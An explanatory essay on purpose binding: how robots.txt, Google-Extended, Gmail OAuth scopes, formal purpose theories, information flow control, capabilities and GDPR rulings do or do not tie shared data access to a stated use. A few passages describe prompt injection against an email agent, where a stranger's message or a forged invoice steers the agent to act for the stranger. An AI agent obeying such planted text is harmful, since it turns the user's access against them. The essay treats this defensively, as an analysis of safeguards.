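# Purpose binding when one data pipeline or permission serves many uses

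## What purpose binding is and why shared access makes it hard

Purpose binding is any legal, technical or organisational arrangement that ties data or access to a stated use and hinders other uses. For example, a laboratory may be allowed to test a blood sample for a diagnosis but not to pass the result to an insurer. Purpose binding is easy to apply when each use has its own channel, but hard when several uses share one, because opening the channel for one use usually opens it for the rest.

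### One page, several uses

A small publisher wants readers to find its articles through Google, so it admits Googlebot, Google's main web crawler, which automatically visits and copies pages. Before fetching an article, Googlebot reads robots.txt, a plain text file on the publisher's site. The webmaster Martijn Koster thought of such files in 1994 because crawlers were overwhelming his site, according to the workshop paper *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*. In 2022, *RFC 9309*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, made the custom a proposed internet standard.

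The file consists of groups. Each group starts with one or more names, known as robots.txt tokens, followed by lines that allow or disallow paths on the site. A crawler follows the group under its own name. If there is none, it follows the group under an asterisk, and if that is missing too, no rules apply. If several rules match an address, the longest match applies, and a tie goes to "allow". A crawler may fetch any address that matches no rule. It may also fetch anything if the server reports that the file does not exist, but it must fetch nothing if the server is failing.

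The publisher's file allows Googlebot, so Googlebot copies the article and Google adds the copy to its search index. The article then appears in search results, as the publisher wanted. When a reader types a question, Google's systems retrieve relevant pages from the index, including the article, and pass their text to a language model, which writes an answer with links. This process, called grounding, gives a finished model content to use in its answer without changing the model itself. A single question can draw in many pages because the model also generates related searches. In an example from Google's guide for website owners, a question about a weedy lawn leads to searches on herbicides and on preventing weeds.

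Google can also put the copy in a training set. Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so the article can still affect that output after the page is gone. The consultation version of *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), confirms that Googlebot collects content for ordinary listings, AI features within search, AI services outside it such as the Gemini assistant, and the development of the models behind them.

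The publisher can refuse some of these uses, each through a different control. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) describes a robots.txt token that names a use rather than a crawler. A site that disallows Google-Extended withholds its pages from the training of future Gemini models and from grounding in the Gemini apps and Vertex AI, Google's service for developers. Google's list of crawlers confirms that no separate crawler uses this name, so it never appears in the publisher's server logs. The token does not keep an article out of the AI answers in Google Search. Google has a separate switch for those, the *Search generative AI control*, but so far only some site owners have it. Every site is included by default, and opting out stops display and grounding but not training. Neither control removes content that has already been used to train a model. Rijo reports that Google told the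 CMA it was not feasible to remove such content from its search models.

### One invoice, a whole mailbox

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to find a plumber's invoice in a Gmail account. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on a person's behalf and chooses many of the steps itself. The language model at its core only produces text, so it acts through tool calls. It writes a structured request, such as a search of the mail for "plumber" and "invoice". The software around the model runs the request and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. The software gets access to the mailbox through OAuth 2.0, a protocol that lets people give a program access to an account without giving it their password.

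According to Google's guide to the protocol, the developer first obtains credentials for the program from Google. The program then sends the user to a consent screen. If the user agrees, Google's authorisation server issues an access token, a credential that the program attaches to each later request. The program should then check which scopes the user granted. A scope, as Google defines it for Gmail, is a string that names the application, the kind of data and the level of access, but not the reason for the access.

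The most likely scope for this task is gmail.readonly, which lets a program read the user's messages and settings. A narrower scope, gmail.metadata, leaves out message bodies, where the amount due probably appears. Google also offers scopes that work only while the user has an add-on running inside Gmail. These fit the task more closely, but an agent that works in the background can't use them. No scope on Google's list limits a program to one sender, one month or one invoice.

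The access can also last a long time. An access token is short-lived, but Google's *OAuth 2.0 for Desktop Apps* says that a program can renew it without the user if it asked for offline access at the start. According to Google's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*, the refresh token used for this stops working if the user revokes access, the user changes the password and the token covers Gmail, the token goes unused for six months, or the account exceeds a limit on the number of tokens. Finding the invoice does not end the access, so an agent that never opens the mailbox again can keep access for six months, and one that opens it every few months can keep access for longer.

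### Access and use

In both cases, access is granted in a single visible event, either a visit recorded in a server log or a click on a consent screen. The data can then be put to any number of uses on machines the grantor cannot inspect. The publisher's log records Googlebot's visit but not how the page is used afterward. A read-only search of the mailbox leaves the messages unchanged, so they don't show that the search took place.

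The two cases differ, though, in what withdrawing access can undo. If the publisher blocks Googlebot tomorrow, it will not get back the copy it has already given away. The mailbox owner granted an ongoing permission, and revoking it ends the agent's access but doesn't affect any messages the agent's operator has kept.

The underlying difficulty is that most familiar tools provide access control, which sets rules on who may obtain data or call a function and takes effect at the moment of access. Enforcing a purpose requires use control, which sets rules on what the recipient may do afterwards. Robots.txt does not even control access, because a crawler that ignores the file can still get the page. Koster and colleagues state that its rules "are not a form of access authorization", and they suggest measures such as a login for owners who need a real barrier.

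The robots.txt standard addresses purpose only by recommending that a crawler's identification string describe what the crawler is for. This would help a lot if every operator ran a separate crawler for each use, since a site could then refuse a use by refusing its crawler, but it achieves little when one crawler serves every use. Google-Extended uses the robots.txt format to tell Google how it may use a page's copy, not whether Googlebot may fetch the page. Only Google can carry out that instruction, and outsiders can hardly verify that it does.

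OAuth scopes, by contrast, do control access. Gmail's servers refuse a request that falls outside the scope, whatever its purpose. Inside the scope, they answer both a search for the invoice and a search for medical letters. Even if the agent's developer is honest, a stranger's email may contain text that leads the agent to act for the stranger, which is an example of the confused deputy problem. Finer scopes reduce the damage. Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* requires developers whose apps handle only particular files in Google Drive to request a per-file scope instead of access to the whole drive. But a scope that limits a program to a single contract doesn't stop it from summarising the contract, selling it or training on it.

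### Bundling and repurposing

Purpose binding can fail at the moment of consent if consent is bundled, meaning that a single yes or no covers several uses and refusing one means losing another. In the forum thread *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a user of the workflow tool n8n wanted to give it read access only and got an error unless he granted everything. Another user explained that the tool's built-in Gmail login adds permission to change and write mail, and suggested building a custom login. This is anecdotal, but the mechanism is clear. Gmail offered a narrower scope, and the built-in login did not request it. Publishers face the same problem with the "nosnippet" tag, which keeps a page's text out of Google's AI answers but, as the CMA points out, also removes the description from its ordinary search listing.

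Repurposing means later using data or access for something other than what it was given for, whether or not the law allows it. In 2025, for example, Meta began using its European users' public posts to develop AI (Euronews, 2026), though people had written those posts for other people to read.

Asking for consent with a separate box for each use prevents bundling, but it doesn't prevent repurposing, because nobody can ask about a use they haven't thought of yet. A company can also avoid the charge of repurposing by bundling more, wording the original purpose so broadly that it covers every later use. European data protection law tries to prevent this through purpose limitation, which requires an organisation to specify its purposes when it collects personal data and forbids it from processing the data in ways incompatible with them. The French data protection authority, CNIL, rejects "development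 of a generative AI model" as too vague a purpose for a training set. It accepts the development of a large language model if the purpose includes a list of foreseeable abilities, such as translating, summarising and writing letters or code. This is more informative but still permits a wide range of uses.

### Four points of enforcement

A purpose can be enforced when access is granted, during use, in a later audit or through a penalty. Narrow scopes enforce it when access is granted, and they do not depend on the recipient's good faith, because a program cannot misuse mail that it never received. Separate crawlers also enforce it at that stage, although a site must still trust the operator not to pass copies from one crawler to the other. Controls on granting access cannot separate two uses that need the same data.

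Enforcement during use can make that distinction. Software could compare each tool call with the task the user set, or it could use information flow control, which attaches labels to data and checks them wherever the data goes. How far the grantor can rely on the check depends largely on who runs it. If the recipient runs it on its own systems and no one else can inspect it, the grantor is relying on something close to the recipient's promise.

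An auditor compares records of what happened with the recipient's stated purpose. Audits can uncover uses that no one foresaw, but only if someone kept the records, and by then a model may already have been trained on the data. Penalties, such as fines or orders to delete, give the recipient a reason to keep to the stated purpose, but they only work if a court or regulator can identify and reach the culprit. That is possible with a large company but generally not with the anonymous author of a malicious email.

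### The case for reuse

Sharing a channel saves money. Google estimated that separate crawlers would cost over £150 million a year. The CMA roughly estimated the cost of electricity alone at £30–45 million a year by taking the electricity use implied by figures from Common Crawl, a non-profit that runs a much smaller crawler, and scaling it up to Google's share of crawling. That is less than a third of Google's figure, and the CMA called the method highly illustrative, but it does suggest that the cost is real. Websites would also bear some of the cost, since each additional crawler adds load to their servers.

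Many second uses are valuable, or at least harmless. Euronews notes that Google's reCAPTCHA, the test that asks visitors to prove they are human, both blocked spam and helped to digitise books and newspapers, because people typed out words that computers struggled to read. Scientists often cannot say at the start of a project everything they will want from their data, so CNIL allows them to state a less precise purpose. The mailbox owner whose agent found the invoice in March may want it to find the warranty in April without another consent screen. A strict rule of one grant for one use would forbid these second uses or require far more consent prompts.

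Cost, however, is a much better argument for a single fetch than for a single permission, because Google can copy a page once and still follow separate instructions for search, grounding and training. In its final *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (June 2026), the CMA required Google to offer better controls but declined to order separate crawlers, on the ground that controls would probably cost materially less. This moves enforcement from the point where Google gets access to a page to the point where it uses the content. A publisher that blocks a crawler can check its own log for visits, whereas one that sets a control relies on Google to follow it when using a copy it already holds. Several publishers and trade bodies argued that separate crawlers would make compliance easier to monitor. The CMA saw no material difference, and it has required Google to file periodic compliance reports, which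 amount to an audit of the controls.

### What evidence can settle

Evidence on which ways of enforcing a purpose work, against whom, and with what drawbacks comes from several sources, each with limits. Theoretical work can define what it means to use something for a purpose and identify violations that a given check would never detect, but it cannot show how often those violations occur. A court or regulator can establish what a company may do, but the ruling doesn't show what the company does a year later. Researchers who measure the web from outside can catch a crawler fetching a page that robots.txt forbids, but they cannot see what happens to the page inside the data centre, where training and grounding take place. Engineers who work there can describe those systems, but the systems are their employer's. In a controlled experiment, researchers can give one agent a broad token and another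 a narrow one, assign both the same tasks, and count how much misuse the narrow token prevented and how many tasks it caused to fail. The comparison is clean, but the researchers devised the tasks and attacks themselves.

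## Formal theory of using something for a purpose

Computer systems usually state access rules in terms of a subject, an object and an operation, such as "Alice may read this file". *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) describes the standard picture of such rules, the access matrix, which has a row for each subject, a column for each object, and the permitted operations in the cells. The cells don't include the purpose of an operation. Adding a purpose would not help by itself, because the computer cannot observe why someone makes a request. A doctor who opens a record to treat a patient sends the database the same request as one who opens it to gossip about a neighbour.

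Privacy policies depend on the reason for access, which ordinary access rules leave out. Byun, Bertino and Li (2004), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, point out that a typical policy lets a company use customer data for billing and customer service without specifying which employees may see it. Many systems add the name of a purpose to an ordinary access rule, but according to *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015), these names are usually bare identifiers with no defined meaning. Software can check that the word "treatment" appears in both a request and a rule, but a match does not establish that anyone is treating a patient.

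### Purpose as part of a plan

Tschantz, Datta and Wing argue in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012) that an action is for a purpose if and only if it is part of a plan for satisfying that purpose as well as possible. An action can be for a purpose without achieving it, since a medical test that finds nothing was still for diagnosis. The action also doesn't have to be necessary. A physician who could either consult a specialist or order an MRI scan does not need the scan, but if the physician orders it, it is for diagnosis. Tschantz and colleagues require only that the action not be redundant, meaning that the purpose would be satisfied less well if the physician left it out and kept the other actions.

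They model planning as a Markov decision process, a standard way to represent choices with uncertain results. The model consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a function t that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The reward r(s, a) measures how well action a in state s serves the purpose, so a different purpose means a different reward function in the same world. A strategy picks one action for each state. The best strategy maximises the expected sum of rewards, where a reward that arrives i steps later counts only γ^i as much. The value of a state under the best strategy is therefore

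V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ t(s, a)(s′) · V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

Their example is a hospital physician who also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. The rules allow the physician to send records there only for treatment, but each referral also brings in money. In the model, an X-ray shows the problem clearly 90% of the time. In the other 10%, the physician cannot diagnose the problem without the practice's test, which succeeds 80% of the time. A diagnosis is worth 12, while taking the X-ray and sending it are worth nothing in themselves.

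Suppose γ is 0.9. If the X-ray is clear, diagnosing at once is worth 12. Sending the X-ray to the practice first delays the diagnosis by a step, which reduces its value to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so a physician who plans only for treatment does not send it. If the X-ray is unclear, sending it is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 and giving up is worth 0, so the physician sends it. Sending the X-ray is therefore for treatment only when the X-ray is unclear, and it is still for treatment if the practice's test then fails.

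Discounting still allows some pointless actions. Once the physician has made the diagnosis, sending the record would not change the total reward. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action called Stop and reject any optimal strategy that continues where another optimal strategy would have stopped.

The researchers also tested whether the definition matches what people mean by "purpose". Paid online participants read four versions of a story in which a hospital case worker shares a patient's record with an outside specialist, under a policy that allows sharing only for treatment. The case worker's sole goal was either to treat the patient or to save the hospital money, and the specialist either succeeded or failed. The researchers excluded 20 people who got basic facts of the stories wrong, which left 187 sets of answers. When the goal was treatment and the specialist failed, 95% said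 the case worker had obeyed the policy. When the goal was to save money and the specialist succeeded, 71% said the case worker had broken the policy and 24% disagreed.

Most participants judged by the plan rather than the result. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that the stories may have encouraged this by mentioning plans. The stories also stated the case worker's goal, which is information an auditor doesn't have.

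### What an auditor can learn from a log

An auditor has to infer a person's purpose from a log. The method of Tschantz and colleagues compares all the behaviour that could have produced the log with all the behaviour that might come from a person planning only for a given purpose. If the two sets do not overlap, the person was not planning for that purpose, but an overlap shows only that they may have been.

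What follows depends on the form of the rule. Some rules allow an action only for a listed purpose, and others forbid it for a listed purpose. For the physician, the possibilities are:

| Log fits a plan for treatment | Log fits a plan for profit | Rule: only for treatment | Rule: not for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Broken | Obeyed |
| No | Yes | Broken | Unproven, worth investigating |
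| Yes | No | Unproven | Obeyed |
| Yes | Yes | Unproven | Unproven |

If the log shows that the physician referred a clear X-ray, the physician has broken the first rule, because no plan for treatment would include that referral. If the X-ray was unclear, the referral fits both treatment and profit. A physician who cared only about the fee, modeled as a reward of 9 for each referral and 0 for everything else, would have sent the same X-ray. Tschantz and colleagues call this "tenable deniability" and advise auditors to concentrate on logs that fit a forbidden purpose and no permitted one.

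They also state that the physician's whole strategy, not just this referral, is optimal for both purposes. That is wrong under the rewards they give, because a pure profit-seeker would also refer the clear X-rays, which are worth 9 each. Over many patients, a physician who plans for treatment would refer about one X-ray in ten and a pure profit-seeker would refer all of them, so a long record can reveal a difference that a single case cannot. A physician who wants the money but refers only unclear X-rays would still escape detection.

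Tschantz and colleagues do not find this very troubling, since such a physician at least does the right things for the wrong reasons. That answer is fair when nothing happens beyond the logged action, but much weaker when hidden actions follow, as when a company fetches a page for its search index and later trains a model on the copy.

The method also requires a detailed log. A log that lists "take X-ray, send, diagnose" without recording whether the X-ray was clear is consistent with both following the rule and breaking it. The auditor must also know what else the physician could have done and how well it would have worked. Because the model assumes perfect planning, the auditor cannot use it to distinguish a physician who refers a clear X-ray by mistake from one who breaks the rule on purpose.

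The calculation may be more useful for writing rules in advance. Tschantz and colleagues considered a regional exchange of medical records and asked when a physician may read the record of someone who might become a patient. If the chance of seeing that person is 1 in 10,000, reading the record counts as treatment only if it would improve care about 9,700 times as much as general medical study would. A hospital could turn this into a rule that physicians may not read a stranger's record unless they have a reason to expect that person as a patient. The models had to be very small, though, since one in which the physician remembered only the last three actions already had 16,250 states, and one audit took up to 70 minutes on a small laptop.

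An action is also not quite the same as a use of information, because a person can read a record for a good reason and later let it influence an unrelated decision. *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2013) extends the account to such cases with a type of decision process that explicitly represents what the agent knows.

### Declaring the purpose in advance

Purpose-based access control avoids having to infer a purpose by making the requester state one. *Purpose Based Access Control of Complex Data for Privacy Protection* (Byun, Bertino and Li, 2005) describes a version in which an organisation first arranges its purposes in a tree, with "general purpose" at the root and branches such as administration, shipping and marketing below it. Marketing divides into direct and third-party marketing, and direct marketing divides into email, phone and post.

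Each piece of data then has a set of allowed purposes and a set of prohibited ones. Allowing a purpose also allows everything below it in the tree, while prohibiting a purpose also prohibits everything below and above it. Prohibitions always override permissions. Suppose the allowed purposes for a customer's data are administration and direct marketing, and the prohibited purpose is direct email. An employee may use the data for a phone campaign, but not for special offers by email, which are below direct email in the tree. The employee also may not request the data for "direct marketing" in general, because that purpose includes email.

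In the 2004 version, a database query ends with its purpose, as in "SELECT name FROM customer FOR marketing". An employee can state a false purpose, and Byun and colleagues concede that the method needs "complete trust on the users". The 2005 version also checks the stated purpose against the employee's role. An administrator might let someone state "service updates" only if that person belongs to the email marketing team, is responsible for sending such updates, and makes the request between 9 am and 5 pm.

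This check shows that the employee is entitled to state the purpose, not that the statement is true. The person who sends service updates can truthfully claim that job, obtain the addresses and sell them. Tschantz and colleagues similarly object that a user in a role can still do things that do not fit the role's purpose. The declaration still stops honest employees from using data in ways the customer refused, and it gives an auditor a specific claim to compare with what the employee did next.

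Other designs rely less on the purpose the requester states. Byun and colleagues suggest registering a simple application for a single purpose, which works only if the application cannot do anything else. In *Enforcing Purpose of Use via Workflows*, Jafari, Safavi-Naini and Sheppard tie purpose to the workflow in which the access takes place, so reading an address as one step in shipping an order counts as access for shipping. Someone still has to decide which sequences of steps belong to which purpose. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) derive an agent's permitted actions from the user's request.

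### Labels that follow the data

All of these checks end once the requester has the data. *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) explains that access control and encryption do not directly regulate where information goes in a system as a whole. Information flow control regulates this by giving anything computed from labelled data a label at least as strict.

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) provides the mathematical structure, a lattice of labels in which any two labels have a single least strict label that satisfies the restrictions of both. Software gives that label to any result computed from data with the two original labels. If a label is a list of allowed purposes, the combined label contains only the purposes on both lists. Suppose a customer's address may be used for shipping and customer service, and the customer's order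 history may be used for customer service and analysis. A file that combines them may be used only for customer service.

Labels also have to follow information that a program reveals without copying. A program might print "yes" if a patient's test is positive and "no" if it is negative. The output contains no part of the medical record but reveals the result, so it needs the record's label. Denning and Denning show in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* that a compiler can check a program for such dependencies before it runs. The check can prove that confidential input does not affect results meant to be non-confidential.

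Hayati and Abadi adapted this method to purposes, as Tschantz and colleagues describe. The programmer labels data with its allowed purposes and labels each unit of code with the purpose it serves. If data for shipping can reach code for marketing, the compiler rejects the program. Inside companies, systems such as Meta's Policy Zones also use labels to restrict where data may flow. Employees no longer declare a purpose with each request, but a programmer must declare what each piece of code is for, and the check is reliable only if that declaration is correct. Tschantz and colleagues add that a label on code can't account for circumstances. It would have to either always allow the physician's referrals or always forbid them, whether or not the X-ray was clear.

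Strict flow control also forbids too much. Its usual standard is noninterference, which requires that confidential inputs not affect public outputs. Even a login page violates it, because rejecting a wrong password reveals something about the correct one. *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, by Sabelfeld and Myers, uses password checking as one of its examples of why programs need declassification, a deliberate exception that releases some information under a looser label. A company might declassify its total sales while keeping each customer's orders restricted. The lattice cannot determine which exceptions are acceptable, so someone has to judge each one.

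Without exceptions, labels tend to spread until they block nearly everything, because combining data can add restrictions but never remove them. If someone adds card details labeled for billing only to the customer service file above, the file's list of allowed purposes becomes empty and nobody may use it. Training an AI model would be an extreme case. A single page labeled for search only would restrict the whole model and all of its output, however little the page contributed to any particular answer. The operator would have to declassify the model, which gives up the restriction, or check the label before training and leave the page out.

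### The confused deputy

A program can also use its access for the wrong purpose without its author or operator wanting it to. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. One of its compilers recorded statistics about its own use, so the staff gave it permission to write files in its home directory, which also contained the company's billing file. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

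The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's rights. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's permissions, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. Checking file names in the compiler would not have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have had legitimate reasons to write there. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two.

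Hardy's preferred solution is the capability, a reference that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability to pass on, and typing the file's name would have no effect. In Miller and colleagues' terms, a capability combines designation (specifying an object) with authority over it. Capabilities also suit least privilege, because each running program can receive its own small set.

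If the agent that looks for a plumber's invoice held a capability for that invoice alone, a stranger's email could not get it to open any other message. But like a narrow scope, the capability would let the agent read the invoice for any reason. Miller and colleagues write that Hardy's compiler used its authority "for the wrong purpose", and they do not claim that capabilities prevent such misuse. The holder still has to remember what each capability is for and use it only for that. Capabilities make this easier by keeping the authorities separate, and they limit the damage from mistakes.

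In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) prove how far this protection goes in a small model programming language. They call a program free from such attacks if, for every protected location, either the attacker cannot affect what the program writes there or the attacker could have written the same thing directly. Capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker supplies the target, as in Hardy's story, but not attacks in which the program already holds the capability it needs and the attacker influences how the program uses it. In one example, a trusted program writes 41 or 42 to a protected location depending on a value that the attacker controls. An agent allowed to pay only the plumber has the same weakness if a forged invoice can change the amount.

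Rajani and colleagues address this gap by labeling each value according to the least trusted source that influenced it and blocking values with untrusted labels from protected locations. If the labels account for influence through a program's choices as well as through copying, this check stops every attack that fits the definition, though tracking choices slows the program. The check also blocks some legitimate influence, such as the effect of the size of a user's file on a compiler's bill. Rajani and colleagues therefore let the programmer exempt particular pieces of code by endorsing them. The programmer has to decide which influences serve the purpose, much as someone has to decide what to declassify.

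### Judging flows by their social context

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum offers a rival account, contextual integrity, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its social context, such as medicine, education or friendship, rather than by anyone's plan. A norm specifies the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a patient tells a physician about an illness in confidence, and the physician may tell a specialist on the same terms. If the physician tells the patient's employer, the flow violates the norm, even if the physician wants to help.

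This account has a practical advantage over the planning account, because an auditor can often identify a recipient more easily than a motive. It also explains why people can object to a new use of something they made public. For example, Meta's use of public posts to develop AI is a different flow from the one between the writers and their readers. On this view, neither the posts being public nor a broad clause in the terms of service determines whether the new use is appropriate.

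Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity has the most difficulty with new uses, which are also the hardest cases for purpose binding. There is no settled norm on whether AI companies may train a language model on a page published for readers, and publishers and AI companies disagree about what the norm should be. Nissenbaum proposes asking whether the new flow of information serves the values and aims of the context at least as well as existing practice does. This question helps structure the dispute, but the two sides can still disagree about the answer.

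The terms of the flow also reintroduce purpose, since they commonly allow the recipient to use the information only for treatment. *Privacy through Accountability* describes a logic based on contextual integrity that its developers used to formalise two American privacy laws, one on medical and one on financial information. Their audit algorithm automatically checks conditions such as the timing of a disclosure, but leaves conditions about purposes and beliefs for somebody to check by other means.

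### What the proofs assume

Each of these proofs holds only if the real system resembles the model. Tschantz and colleagues prove that their exact algorithm correctly decides whether a fully recorded behaviour fits a purpose, given an accurate model of the choices available. Flow control protects data only while it stays in software that checks the labels, so the protection ends when an engineer exports the data to a spreadsheet. A program can also leak information through side effects such as its running time. Researchers have to examine actual hospitals, companies and agents to find out how often these assumptions fail.

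No analysis can distinguish a permitted use from a forbidden one if both produce the same observations. The auditor must either observe more, for example by inspecting the operator's internal records, or get the operator to change the system so that the two uses produce different observations. Using separate crawlers for search and training makes the visits distinguishable, but it doesn't show whether a copy later passes from the search index to the training set.

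## European rulings on reusing personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it kept to the purposes it specified. This places the burden of proof on whoever holds the data rather than on outsiders, who often cannot tell whether a use is permitted. The regulation covers only information about identifiable people, so it can help a customer whose complaints end up in a training set but does little for a publisher whose articles on lawn care do.

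### How the GDPR ties data to a purpose

Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR allows an organisation to collect personal data only for purposes that are specified, explicit and legitimate. A purpose is specified if it is detailed enough to show which uses it covers. Regulators usually reject phrases such as "marketing purposes" or "future research" as too vague. A purpose is explicit if the organisation states it clearly enough that its staff, customers and regulator would all understand it the same way. A legitimate purpose must comply with the law as a whole, including employment and consumer law.

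The organisation also needs a legal basis, even when its purpose is clear. Article 6(1) lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a public task, and the "legitimate interests" of the organisation or a third party, unless the person's own interests and rights outweigh them. A shop can rely on its contract with a customer to use a delivery address, but not to train a model on that address, because it can deliver the parcel without doing so.

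Article 5(1)(b) forbids only new purposes that are incompatible with the original one. If the person consents to the new use, or a law provides for it, the organisation may go ahead. Otherwise Article 6(4) requires an assessment based on five factors: the link between the old purpose and the new one, the context in which the organisation collected the data, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). The list is open-ended, and the regulation assigns no weights to the factors.

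It is not entirely clear whether a compatible use also needs its own legal basis. According to Recital 50, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, it does not. Regulators tend to be stricter. CNIL, for example, tells developers to treat building an AI system and operating it as separate activities and to identify a legal basis for each. A cautious organisation will make sure that a new use is compatible and also has its own legal basis.

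The GDPR presumes that reusing data for scientific or historical research, statistics or public archives is compatible with the original purpose, as long as the organisation adopts safeguards such as using no more data than it needs. PANELFIT's *Purpose compatibility*, guidance from an EU-funded project, recommends considering the ordinary compatibility factors even when this presumption applies. Companies therefore have a reason to call their work research. For privately funded projects, CNIL applies five criteria, all of which the project should normally meet: novelty, creativity, uncertainty about the outcome, a systematic method, and results that others can reproduce or transfer. An experiment on training models with less data, documented for publication, could qualify. A company that tunes a chatbot for sale and publishes nothing would be much less likely to qualify.

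The EU Court of Justice applied the compatibility test to a shared pipeline in *Digi* (C-77/21, 2022). Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had a server failure in 2018. It copied customers' data from its live systems into a separate test database to run tests and fix the fault, then forgot to delete the test database. In 2019 an ethical hacker accessed the data of about 322,000 people through that database and told the company. Digi fixed the vulnerability and reported the breach to the Hungarian authority, which fined it 100 million forints.

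The Court held that copying the data was not unlawful in itself. Its lawfulness depended on whether there was a concrete, logical and sufficiently close link between testing and the purpose for which customers had originally given their data. The judges pointed out that errors in the database could disrupt the service customers had paid for, which suggested such a link, but they left the final assessment to the Hungarian court. Keeping the copy after the tests breached the rule on storage limitation, which forbids an organisation from holding personal data for longer than its purpose requires, because the purpose of the copy had ended when Digi fixed the fault.

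### Old support chats as training data

The test becomes harder to apply when the new use is training an AI model. Suppose a broadband company has kept five years of chats between customers and its support staff. In one, a customer asks for a quick repair because she is at home recovering from surgery. The company is considering whether to use the chats to train a model that drafts replies for its own staff, or to give them to a supplier that is training a general-purpose model for many clients.

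Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)* explains the link between purposes as how closely they are connected in substance. Drafting replies is close to the original purpose, since both serve to fix customers' faults, while training the supplier's model is remote from it. But the answer depends on how one describes the original purpose. The reply-drafting model is almost a continuation if that purpose was "to provide customer support", but it serves a new purpose if the original was "to repair this customer's router".

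The context includes the customer's relationship with the company and what she could reasonably expect. She had to use the chat to get her router repaired, and she probably expected the staff to read it and perhaps a manager to review it. The company may reply that its privacy policy mentioned AI, but the EDPB (2024), the board of Europe's data protection authorities, concludes that such a mention does not necessarily mean that people can reasonably expect the use. It reaches this conclusion in Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, in the related setting of legitimate interests. The board also considers it relevant whether the data would only adapt the service to the customer who supplied it or would change the model for everyone.

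The nature of the data causes the most trouble. A remark about surgery counts as health data, and Article 9 forbids companies to process health data unless one of a few exceptions applies, even if the new purpose is compatible with the original one. As the EDPB recalls, the Court of Justice has held that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when it collects them, the ban covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. On a strict reading, a company could be barred from using a large archive because one sentence in it mentions surgery.

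One possible consequence is that the supplier's model reproduces part of a chat and shows a customer's address to a stranger. An employee who checks a draft, by contrast, may catch the address before it reaches anyone else. The company could reduce this risk with safeguards such as replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, removing passages about health, announcing the plan some months before training, and letting customers refuse without giving a reason.

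A careful company could probably defend the reply-drafting model if it masked the chats first. It would struggle to defend giving the chats to the supplier without consent. Both conclusions are judgment calls, because the regulation does not specify how much masking is enough when the new purpose is far from the original one. The EDPB has not specified this either. It left Article 6(4) out of its opinion on AI models, except to note that it may be relevant and that national authorities should assess whether it applies.

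The assessment may also need repeating. In *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, Funta and Kohlenz (2026) argue that training, validating and applying a model are legally distinct stages, and that each may involve a change of purpose. If the broadband company later used its reply-drafting model to predict which customers were about to cancel, it could not rely on the earlier assessment, even though it had collected no new data.

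### Consent that covers several uses

A company can avoid the compatibility test by asking for consent, but the GDPR restricts how it may ask. Under Article 7(4), anyone judging whether consent was freely given must take "utmost account" of whether the company made its service conditional on consent to processing that the service doesn't need. Under Recital 43, consent is presumed not to be free if people cannot agree to different processing operations separately when separate consent would be appropriate. These rules discourage bundled consent but don't ban it outright.

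The first large test came in January 2019, when the French data protection authority fined Google €50 million. The case concerned how people created a Google account while setting up an Android phone. They had to accept the terms of service and agree to all the data processing described in the privacy policy, so a single agreement covered personalised advertising, speech recognition and every other use. To refuse personalised advertising, they had to click "More options" and untick a box that was ticked by default.

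The authority found the consent neither specific nor unambiguous. It also found that users were not properly informed, because Google had described its purposes too vaguely and spread the relevant details over several documents, some five or six clicks away. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine in 2020. Google could still use one account for many services, but it had to give users a real choice about one of the uses, which a company can do with a better consent screen.

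In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court of Justice considered a German competition authority decision that barred Meta from requiring Facebook users to let it combine their Facebook activity with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites and apps. Meta relied on several legal bases, including its contract with users. The Court held that a contract justifies only processing that is objectively indispensable to the service. It doubted that personalised content met that standard, because Meta could offer an equivalent service without it.

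The remaining legal basis was consent. The Court held that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but its dominance makes it harder to prove that users consented freely. Users must be able to refuse individual operations that the contract does not need without giving up the service altogether. If necessary, the company may charge "an appropriate fee" for an equivalent alternative. Users should also be able to consent separately to the use of data from outside Facebook. The Court didn't rule out "product improvement", a purpose that many companies would like to use for AI training, as a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this purpose could outweigh users' rights, given the scale of the processing and because users could not reasonably expect it.

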